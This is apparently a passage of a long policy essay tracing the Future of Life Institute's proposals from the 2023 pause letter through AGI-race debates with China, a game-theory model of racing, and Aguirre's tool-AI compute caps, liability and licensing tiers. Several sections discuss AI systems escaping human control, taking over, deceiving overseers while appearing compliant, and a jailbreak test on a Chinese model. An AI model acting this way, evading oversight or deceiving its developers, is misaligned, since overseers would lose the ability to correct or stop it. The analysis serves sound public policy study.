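No company paused in response to the letter. By 30 May FLI itself saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought that competition had intensified. Looking back in 2025, The Decoder concluded that the letter had had no impact on the industry's pace. (OpenAI did halt some training in 2026, but by its own decision and for weeks rather than months.)

If, as Altman's remark about GPT-5 suggests, OpenAI was not training anything larger than GPT-4 in April 2023, it may have been doing what the letter asked for at least part of the six months. But it had planned this regardless of the letter and let nobody verify it. It also kept extending GPT-4, for example with a plug-in that let the model browse the internet, and a limit on new training runs does not cover that kind of work.

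In June, Musk said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). In September, Tegmark similarly said that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down without being branded "Luddite scaremongers" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Tegmark had an obvious reason to say this after the request failed, and FLI had described a pause by the companies as its "central hope" in its FAQ. But the doubts in the March newsletter make his account more believable.

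The letter did better when judged by Tegmark's aim. He credited it with Senate hearings and with politicians' new willingness to ask questions. FLI also pointed to emergency meetings at the White House and to polls in which most Americans favoured slowing down. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming people, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Marcus was unimpressed, saying "No new laws have passed" in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

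### The statement that company heads did sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, this time including Altman and Hassabis. The signatories also included Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. Musk and Wozniak did not sign, and neither did anyone at Meta.

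The statement makes a graver claim than the pause letter, which never used the word "extinction", but it has no addressee, sets no deadline and proposes no restriction. Hendrycks said that a longer text might bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, gave a less generous explanation, saying that the statement made the technology seem powerful while leaving its makers free to do as they liked. He also noted that Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance, then signed a 22-word statement that had hardly any.

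The two explanations are compatible, and the signatures fit both. Altman and Hassabis would publicly call AI a possible cause of extinction, but they did not endorse a six-month limit on training. That weakens the case for FLI's belief that the laboratories wanted a pause and were only waiting for each other. Altman and Hassabis may have doubted that others would comply, or disliked the letter's wording, but they could still have proposed their own terms.

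The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not written the statement but supported it, and on the same day it published proposals for restrictions, which the statement lacked. Its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) recommended treaties modelled on those for nuclear and biological weapons and an international agency to enforce limits. FLI still wanted a pause on systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art", but it no longer mentioned six months or any other end date.

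### From companies to Congress

In April, FLI had begun preparing in case the labs refused to pause. *Policymaking in the Pause* offered governments seven recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Most of them turned an item from the letter's list of governance measures into something a legislature could require or fund.

| The pause letter, March 2023 | *Policymaking in the Pause*, April 2023 |
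|---|---|
| Auditing and certification | Accredited outside auditors must certify high-risk systems before release |
| Oversight of capable systems and large pools of compute | Developers get large amounts of compute only after a full risk assessment; governments monitor data centres |
| New regulators | National agencies that set thresholds, order impact assessments and enforce the results |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI |
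| Watermarking, to identify synthetic media and trace leaked models | Mandatory watermarks in models; chatbots must disclose that they are not human |
| Public money for safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No counterpart |

The rule on compute was the most drastic. FLI wanted chips with built-in software to alert regulators to an unauthorised training run, and wanted chip suppliers and cloud companies to check their customers' identities. A government with these powers could stop a dangerous system before anyone built it. FLI chose compute partly because few companies make the necessary chips. Tegmark later compared controlling compute to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium.

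Strict liability means that a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company was careless, which is difficult when even the company cannot explain what its system did. In its paper, FLI somewhat inconsistently justified strict liability as a penalty for developers who fail "to exercise necessary diligence", which is closer to negligence.

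In September, as the proposed six months ended, FLI called for developers to register large amounts of computing hardware and to obtain licences before releasing powerful systems. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," Aguirre said. Jaan Tallinn had used a similar metaphor in 2015, but he mentioned only acceleration and steering, not brakes.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people, took the licensing proposal to Congress on 25 October 2023. They addressed *AI Licensing for a Better Future* to eight members, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The two groups supported a federal licensing system like the one senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed, with the strictest checks for the most capable models. A new agency would refuse permission to deploy an advanced system unless its developer could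 show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency would test for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control, which partly answered the complaint about present harms.

The October letter calls for more legal force than the March one but is narrower. It does not mention a pause, and the licence it describes covers deployment rather than training. A month earlier, Albergotti had suggested to Tegmark that if regulators test a system only once it exists, they may already be too late. Tegmark replied that governments regulate dangerous research on viruses as well as the sale of medicines. FLI's May recommendations had likewise proposed requiring an audit before any large training run, but the letter to Congress left this out.

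Some people who wanted more regulation also criticised licensing. After senators discussed the idea at a hearing that spring, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies obtain a licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when something goes wrong. FLI's April paper had proposed strict liability, which would address this concern, but the October letter does not mention liability.

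In March 2024, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) still described the AI race as "out-of-control and unregulated". The letter to Congress had also called for "binding international agreements", with China among the countries negotiating them. This put FLI at odds with people in Washington who saw China as the reason to develop AI faster.

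## Opposition to an AGI race with China and to a Manhattan Project for AGI

By 2024, some AI executives and national-security specialists wanted the United States and its allies to build AGI before China did, and then negotiate from strength. FLI's Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), an essay he wrote under his own name. He argued that a race to AGI would have no winner, because whoever finished first would probably lose control of what they had built.

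### The case for reaching AGI first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this plan the "entente" strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage Tegmark quoted, a coalition of democracies gains a lead, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It then uses AI for military superiority and offers a share of the benefits to any country that supports it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union fell.

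In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he explained why second place would be dangerous. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government with powerful AI would not need their cooperation. It could read everyone's messages, identify the disloyal and police them with drones. Nuclear weapons might not protect other countries, because AI could help an attacker find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Other defences would work only if the defender had comparable AI. A country that took the lead might keep it permanently through recursive self-improvement.

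Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the American government to take over its development. He also wanted a comfortable lead over China, so that the United States could slow down for safety at the critical moment.

Amodei came to rely on the same argument. If democracies denied China chips for a few years, he wrote, they would gain a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. *2028* (2026), published by his company Anthropic, estimated that the current lead was at least several months and said that tighter export controls could secure one of 12 to 24 months. In a close race, Anthropic argued, companies would skip safety tests to release sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is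 a better argument than the one Tegmark had quoted in 2024, because it treats the lead as a means to safety. But it depends on the leader slowing down once it is ahead, and Amodei also wanted democracies to keep moving "fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies".

The plan's most official supporter was the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the new program to give multi-year government contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies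 a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

The Commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part describes superintelligence, so the commissioners were recommending a race to the technology that FLI later wanted governments to prohibit. In their recommendation, they set no safety condition and did not mention the possibility of losing control. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they described the United States and China as "neck and neck", but they were referring to emerging technologies in general, so the remark does not show that China was racing to build AGI.

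Amodei's plan includes allies and an offer to everyone else, while the Commission's is a national programme. Both fail if the winner cannot control what it builds, and Tegmark attacked them on those grounds.

### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark's first premise was that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. His argument did not depend on a specific date. He noted that forecasts for AGI had shortened from decades to years, while research on control had proved harder than many people expected. Companies were mostly training language models not to say harmful things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid that connected language models to memory, databases and other programs, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

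Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said that if a company claimed to have a plan but to be keeping it from competitors, he would call that a lie, since a company that lost the race would still want its rival's AGI to be under control. The argument is not conclusive, because a company might expect to win, or might fear that a detailed plan would show competitors how to build AGI as well as how to control it.

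He concluded from this premise that the contest was a "suicide race", in which both countries would "lose massively" if either reached AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage. He pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agreed with him that AI smarter than humans could take over, and differed only in predicting that they would keep control. He also argued that an American attempt to win would make a Chinese one almost certain, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

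Tegmark's last step was for each country to set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and to let companies sell any AI tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show that it was controllable. He wanted them to show this in numbers, citing nuclear reactors, whose designers must keep the chance of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. The standards for AGI would cover development as well as release, whereas FLI's 2023 licensing letter to Congress had left out development.

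He did not think this required a treaty. He argued that neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a domestic company build something that could overthrow it, so each would stop its own companies. Afterwards the two would have a shared reason to align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. He called the result a "detente", the term for the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

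### A two-player example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows which parts of this argument work. The United States and China each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. If neither races, both score 0. If one wins and keeps control, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If either races, people lose control with probability *p*, in which case both countries lose 100.

A country that races alone gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 100 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. The expected payoff for the country that holds back is −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain of 10 and loss of 10 cancel out, leaving each with an expected payoff of −100*p*.

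| Expected score for the United States | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0 | −10 − 90*p* |
| United States races | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If China holds back, the United States does better by racing only when 10 − 110*p* is more than 0, meaning *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, racing alone is worse than holding back, so neither country wants to break a mutual halt. Tegmark's conclusion therefore does not require disaster to be likely, since a 10% chance is enough in this example.

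If China is racing, the United States expects −10 − 90*p* from holding back and −100*p* from racing, so racing is better for every *p* below 1. At *p* = 20%, it expects −28 if it holds back and −20 if it races. The danger is there either way, so the United States may as well have a chance of winning. The same is true for China, so both can end up racing even though each would prefer that neither did.

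For any *p* between 1/11 and 1, then, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will cooperate. The United States should hold back only if its confidence that China will too is greater than (1 − *p*)/(10*p*). That threshold is 90% when *p* is 10%, 40% when *p* is 20%, and 10% when *p* is 50%.

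This exposes a gap in Tegmark's last step. Self-interest alone is enough to keep a country from racing only when *p* is 1, because then holding back is never worse than racing. At any lower value, each government must either trust that the other has stopped or be able to check.

The example also leaves out the best argument for the entente, because it assumes the danger is the same whether one country races or two. Suppose a lone leader with time to spare runs a 5% risk, while two close rivals run a 20% risk. Racing alone is then worth 4.5 to the leader, and the other country does better by staying out (−14.5) than by joining (−20). Amodei hoped to put China in roughly that second position. But the payoffs are the same for both countries, so each would want to be the one that races. If neither gave way, they would end up in the close race that both Anthropic and Tegmark feared.

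### Objections to Tegmark

Most of the detailed criticism came from readers of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, some of whom worked on AI safety. One commenter, Noosphere89, thought the central question was whether losing control to machines is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. He guessed that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% unless someone acted to prevent it. If these guesses are right, they would explain how Amodei could take the danger of AI seriously and still want to race.

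The example can account for this objection if the loser of the race loses 50 instead of 10, because it would live under a foreign dictatorship. At *p* = 20%, the United States would then have to be more than 67% sure that China was holding back before holding back itself, up from 40%. The prospect of Chinese rule makes misjudging China's intentions much more harmful, but a mutual halt remains just as attractive.

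Another reader noted that the two dangers are connected, because a government can use AI to rule forever only if it keeps control of the AI. If people have a 50% chance of keeping control, and such a government has a 60% chance of becoming permanent when they do, the overall chance of permanent rule is 30%. A more convincing case for Tegmark's first premise therefore leaves less reason to fear a Chinese victory in particular.

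Tegmark replied that fear of dictatorship was still no reason for anyone to build something they could not control. He argued that if both countries built only AI they could control, nuclear deterrence would continue and neither would try to conquer the other. But a controllable system might still be powerful enough to find submarines, which is why Amodei doubts that deterrence will last. A critic in Current Affairs called the entente's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected to giving the American military such power. Amodei partly agrees. He fears that democratic governments could use these tools against their own citizens, and wants strict limits on mass surveillance and propaganda.

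The next objection was that China would not hold back. A reader named Akash, who favoured cooperation, asked what Tegmark would do if there were strong evidence that China was rushing to build AGI. It seemed to Akash that the United States could then only race or hope that China changed its mind. Tegmark answered that each country would stop for its own sake, whatever the other did, and that their leaders had not yet done so because they did not understand the danger. This avoids the question, because Akash had asked about a China that did not share Tegmark's view of the danger. In the example, holding back is the worse choice in that case.

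Other readers objected that a government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while its military secretly worked on AGI. One was sure that both countries would agree to pause if each could verify that the other had paused, but thought this would be much harder to verify than a nuclear agreement. Another doubted that any halt could last, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms would bring AGI within reach of small data centres, and eventually of home computers, within about ten years. Amodei likewise wrote in 2026 that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

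The evidence about China is mixed. Tegmark believed that its leaders were, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western ones, though Noosphere89 found his evidence weak. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cited an American government test in which a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and the figures, which concern company practices, do not show whether the Communist Party would stop the companies if it thought its own power was at stake.

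The remaining objection was that *p* may be low. Amodei considers it a real risk that AI systems will turn against people, but he denies that this is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He argues that neat theories about AI behaviour have often turned out wrong, and that real models have a messy mixture of humanlike motives instead of one fixed goal. One LessWrong reader, who had published his own methods for keeping AI agents under control, concluded that the AGI race was "not clearly a suicide race". Noosphere89 also offered a plan in answer to Tegmark's challenge. Tegmark replied that it contained no proofs and none of the numerical limits on risk that regulators require for much less dangerous technology.

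Neither side could measure *p*, and small differences in the estimate can change which policy a government prefers. In the example, a government that put *p* at 5% would race and one that put it at 15% would prefer a mutual halt, but a panel of experts could easily disagree by more than that. At a *p* of 9%, a self-interested country would still barely gain by racing alone, yet that risk is about 90,000 times the yearly chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown that Tegmark said regulators accept. Much of the disagreement is about which standard to use. Tegmark judged AGI as a safety regulator would, while Amodei compared the risk of building it with the risk of letting an enemy build it first.

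Even a high *p* might not persuade everyone. As one reader pointed out, people who believe they can safely study AGI in a sealed laboratory may want to build it quickly to find out how dangerous it is. Warnings would make them spend more on the race, unless the warnings also convinced them the system would escape.

### American and Chinese positions in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei (2026) again proposed the entente strategy in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he now also wanted the coalition to coordinate on safety, and hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

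In June Amodei's company, Anthropic, moved closer to Tegmark's position, although he had called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable" in January. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported Anthropic's suggestion that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together under effective verification, which made both the United States and China essential.

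President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not "stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the industrial revolution, but that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that he also likened warnings from AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change, which he dismisses too. Earlier that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).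 The American government was now less willing to accept international limits on AI than the heads of two companies that would be subject to them.

Trump nevertheless agreed to talk to China about AI. American and Chinese officials had already discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which are almost identical except that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council the "AI Dialogue".

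The American name for the dialogue is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers AI of every kind, and its title does not commit either country to a position on superintelligence in FLI's sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the State Council's text did not use it.

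The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. According to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi said publicly that AI should remain "under human control". Tegmark had expected the Chinese leadership to have that aim, but Xi's statement did not commit him to any limit on Chinese laboratories. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China later called the dialogue an "important pathway". Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk shared by the two countries but expected them to keep competing. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,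 said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

An incident channel could help in an emergency. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, Washington could warn Beijing before it mistook the attack for an act of war. But neither government could learn from the channel whether the other was secretly training a more powerful system. In the two-player example, each country needs to know this before it can safely hold back.

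FLI wanted governments to start working on that problem. On 28 September, three days after the summit, its policy director, Mark Brakel, issued *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), which urged countries to "ramp up investment in hardware verification technology" that could make a future deal involving both China and the United States possible. This technology would let one country check how another is using its AI chips. Brakel also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, without waiting for a deal. Like Tegmark, he thought governments could act at home first. But in 2024 Tegmark had expected self-interest to stop both countries and cooperation to follow, whereas Brakel wanted governments to invest in ways to check each other before any deal.

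## Tool AI in place of AGI: the proposals of 2023 to 2025

In his 2024 essay, Max Tegmark proposed that governments that give up AGI let companies build AI tools that meet safety standards instead. Anthony Aguirre, who founded FLI with him, had been working on a similar idea since 2023. Both men use "tool AI" to mean AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Over successive versions of one paper, Aguirre tried to write rules that would allow tool AI but prohibit AGI.

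### From "Close the Gates" to "Keep the Future Human"

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) argued against building "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning systems at least as good as people at nearly all tasks. "Not now, perhaps not ever," he wrote. The paper is dated 17 November 2023, eight months after the pause letter and about three weeks after FLI had asked Congress to license the deployment of advanced models. Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, said the paper was not FLI's official position, but he wanted something close to a ban almost two years before FLI did.

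Aguirre expected people to lose control of such systems for several reasons. Developers can train a model to say the right things, but they have no method for making it care what people want. He compared such a model to a psychopath who knows the rules and acts as if he cares when it suits him. Even with such a method, developers would have to choose between a system that always obeyed, which would carry out harmful orders, and one that always did good, which would refuse some orders and so would not be fully under control. And if one company had a perfectly obedient system, far ahead of all others, rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. This last argument is the most damaging to the entente strategy because better safety research would not solve this problem.

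Aguirre revised the paper after Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays. He found their case that AGI was coming soon stronger than their case that anyone would control it. In March 2025 he published a much longer version, *Keep the Future Human*. It was still not a statement of FLI's position, but he now described it as "compatible" with that position. He kept the 2023 paper's main measure, a limit on compute, as a barrier to superintelligence, and added liability and licensing to deal with AGI.

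The limit became much looser. In the earlier versions Aguirre put the "gate" near GPT-4's level, at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second for running. In 2025 he proposed 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>, which are 100 times and 10,000 times as high. By his 2023 figures, the largest training runs had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, a pace at which a hundredfold increase takes two and a half years. He noted that 10<sup>27</sup> was more than anyone had yet used, so no company would have had to withdraw a product. The 2025 limit would have let the largest models grow for a while longer, whereas the 2023 limit would have stopped their growth immediately.

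### Three properties and three systems

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts a system as AGI only if it is strong in all three. A system is autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It is intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, when it is also general, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre would therefore classify a system that answered every question as well as an expert but never acted on its own as a tool, although it would be AGI under the usual definition.

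Tool AI covers any system that lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control. Systems with only one of the properties are the easiest to manage, while those with two are more useful and riskier. Aguirre accepts that tools can do harm, but he distinguishes the danger of a chainsaw, which can kill its user, from that of a pet tiger.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, performs at an expert level but does only one job and takes no actions, so it has intelligence without generality or autonomy. Training it took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which Aguirre cites as evidence that very useful systems fit well within the limits.

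GPT-4 is harder to classify. Aguirre lists it as general but neither autonomous nor expert. Yet he also cites work on AutoGPT, a program that prompts GPT-4 repeatedly so that it pursues a goal without a person involved at each step. If outside programmers could do that, someone could "easily" make GPT-4 autonomous, at least in a weak sense. His classification works only if a system must also complete such tasks reliably to count as autonomous.

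A late-2026 software agent, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with programming tools, appears to have all three properties. It is general, because the same model that writes code can answer questions about medicine or law. It is autonomous, because it can write a program, run it and fix the errors without a person at each step. It should also match human experts, because Aguirre listed o3, a much older OpenAI model, as doing so.

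A company could still present such an agent as a tool, for example by selling it only for writing code and having a programmer approve each change. But changing one setting may remove the approval step, and oversight can be limited even with that step in place. If the agent works through a long task and the programmer looks only at the finished code, one approval covers a series of decisions that nobody watched.

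Under Aguirre's wording, this case goes against the company, because autonomy includes what someone could easily make the system do. But anyone with access to a capable general model can write a program that lets it act, so a strict regulator could use the same wording to classify almost every such model as AGI, including those that companies sell only to answer questions.

### The four measures

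The first measure in *Keep the Future Human* is compute accounting. Aguirre wanted a standards body to define how to count compute, and governments to require reports on every model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second in use. The second figure is roughly the computing speed of 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Developers would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and later attach a cryptographically signed compute total to each output.

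The count would cover every computation that could have changed the output, including the compute behind any other model that supplied training data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one with another 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The small model's total is 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is over the cap, although its own training used less than a third of what the cap allows. The rule would slow recursive self-improvement, since each model trained on the previous one's output inherits its total. Strangely, a model trained on unedited chatbot text from the internet might also inherit other companies' compute, because the count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

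The second measure is the pair of hard caps, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a second for running a model. About 116,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would reach the total cap in 100 days. The cap on running is generous, since Aguirre had estimated in 2023 that a model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second to process text as fast as a person. It would allow the equivalent of 10,000 such models working together. He conceded that the caps might allow some dangerous systems, and that only a much lower limit would prevent AGI from disrupting society.

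Better algorithms would weaken the caps further. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a system that needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2025 would need a tenth of that two and a half years later. An international agency could lower the caps in response, but Aguirre warns that at this rate they would not stay useful for very long.

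Aguirre also suggested how to introduce the caps. The American government would first ask companies to stop all training runs above the limit, for national security reasons, and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year, large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. If governments can check compliance, which is disputed, the plan handles the problem of trust better than Tegmark's essay did, because the United States would not have to keep holding back while China raced.

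The third measure is strict liability. Creating or running a system with all three properties would legally count as "abnormally dangerous", like handling explosives. Victims could claim full damages from any responsible company, and the companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop. Aguirre hoped that companies facing these risks would not develop AGI until they could make it controllable.

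A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by qualifying for a "safe harbour", which would cover systems that are weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, and systems at or below a tenth of the compute caps. Systems in the last group would need only credible compute figures. The others would need a safety case (a written argument with evidence) and approval from an agency or an accredited auditor. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it stays so "even under modest modification", so the software agent with an approval step would not qualify.

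Regulation is the fourth measure, and it sorts systems into five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
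| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk; a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 would both be in tier 1. A late-2026 agent would be in tier 3, or in tier 4 if its total compute were over the cap. Aguirre concluded in the paper that "we must not build AGI", but tier 3 requires a licence rather than imposing a ban. These positions are consistent only if no developer can yet give the required guarantees, which was his view. Tier 4 is a conditional prohibition. The main advance over FLI's 2023 letter to Congress is that tier 3 requires the government to approve a plan before training begins.

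### Whether tools stay tools

The main objection to tool AI is that customers want autonomy. A business that buys a passive assistant still has to pay someone to act on its advice, which an agent might make unnecessary. Companies that sell tools will therefore lose customers to companies that sell agents, and both will keep adding autonomy to their products. Aguirre partly agrees. He wrote in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggested training systems to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make the product worse at something customers will pay for.

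His better reply is that the law can change what companies want to sell, but the effect depends on the size of the harm. Suppose removing the approval step from a software agent would earn its maker an extra $50 million a year, with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the company would remove the step even if it had to pay for all the damage. If the chance were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 million and the company would keep the step. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage also gives an expected damage of $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million and it would remove the step. Strict liability therefore fails in the case that worries FLI most. Aguirre accepted that liability was "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale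 risk and relied on licensing and the caps instead.

Aguirre also argued that people can get nearly everything they want without AGI. Physicists do not need an artificial physicist, he wrote, because human physicists already exist and would gain more from good tools. He admitted that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, which he called "a real cost", but he still thought it better to wait, since humanity could build AGI later and could not undo it once built. This argument concerns the good of humanity as a whole, which a company choosing between an assistant and an agent has no reason to consider unless a law requires it.

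For customers who want one system that can do everything, Aguirre proposed combining several limited ones. A general model might call on narrow programs and other models. The parts would communicate in language that people can read, and no single part would be close to AGI. But Tegmark expected the first AGI to be this kind of hybrid. Readable messages would help a supervisor only if the parts worked slowly enough to follow. Aguirre knew this, and his limit on running speed was partly meant to keep people involved. The 2025 cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a second would do much less to keep them involved than the 2023 cap.

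Tegmark's reply to the objection is to require proof of safety. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed building systems with safety properties that mathematicians or other programs can formally prove. If people could prove that an off-switch will always work, it would matter less how much autonomy customers wanted. Aguirre supported the idea but wrote in 2025 that it worked only for "quite short programs and simple properties", though he expected AI to make longer proofs possible. Proving that an off-switch works would also not guarantee that anyone notices in time that a system needs to be switched off.

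The software agents of 2026 show that the objection was right about a market without Aguirre's rules. American companies built the agents when neither his caps nor his liability rule was law in the United States, so the agents do not show what would happen under those rules. They do make the definition of autonomy more important. To keep tools from becoming agents, a government would have to restrict capable general models as well as the products that let them act, which would leave less room for tool AI than Aguirre suggests.

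### FLI's advice to the Trump administration

In the same month as *Keep the Future Human*, FLI sent the White House advice on a planned national AI strategy. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked for a moratorium on future AI systems "with the potential to escape human control", including those that can improve or copy themselves. The proposed moratorium had no end date or compute threshold, and Van Beek said only that it would give the government time to develop safeguards. The 2017 Asilomar principles had allowed self-improving or self-copying systems under strict controls.

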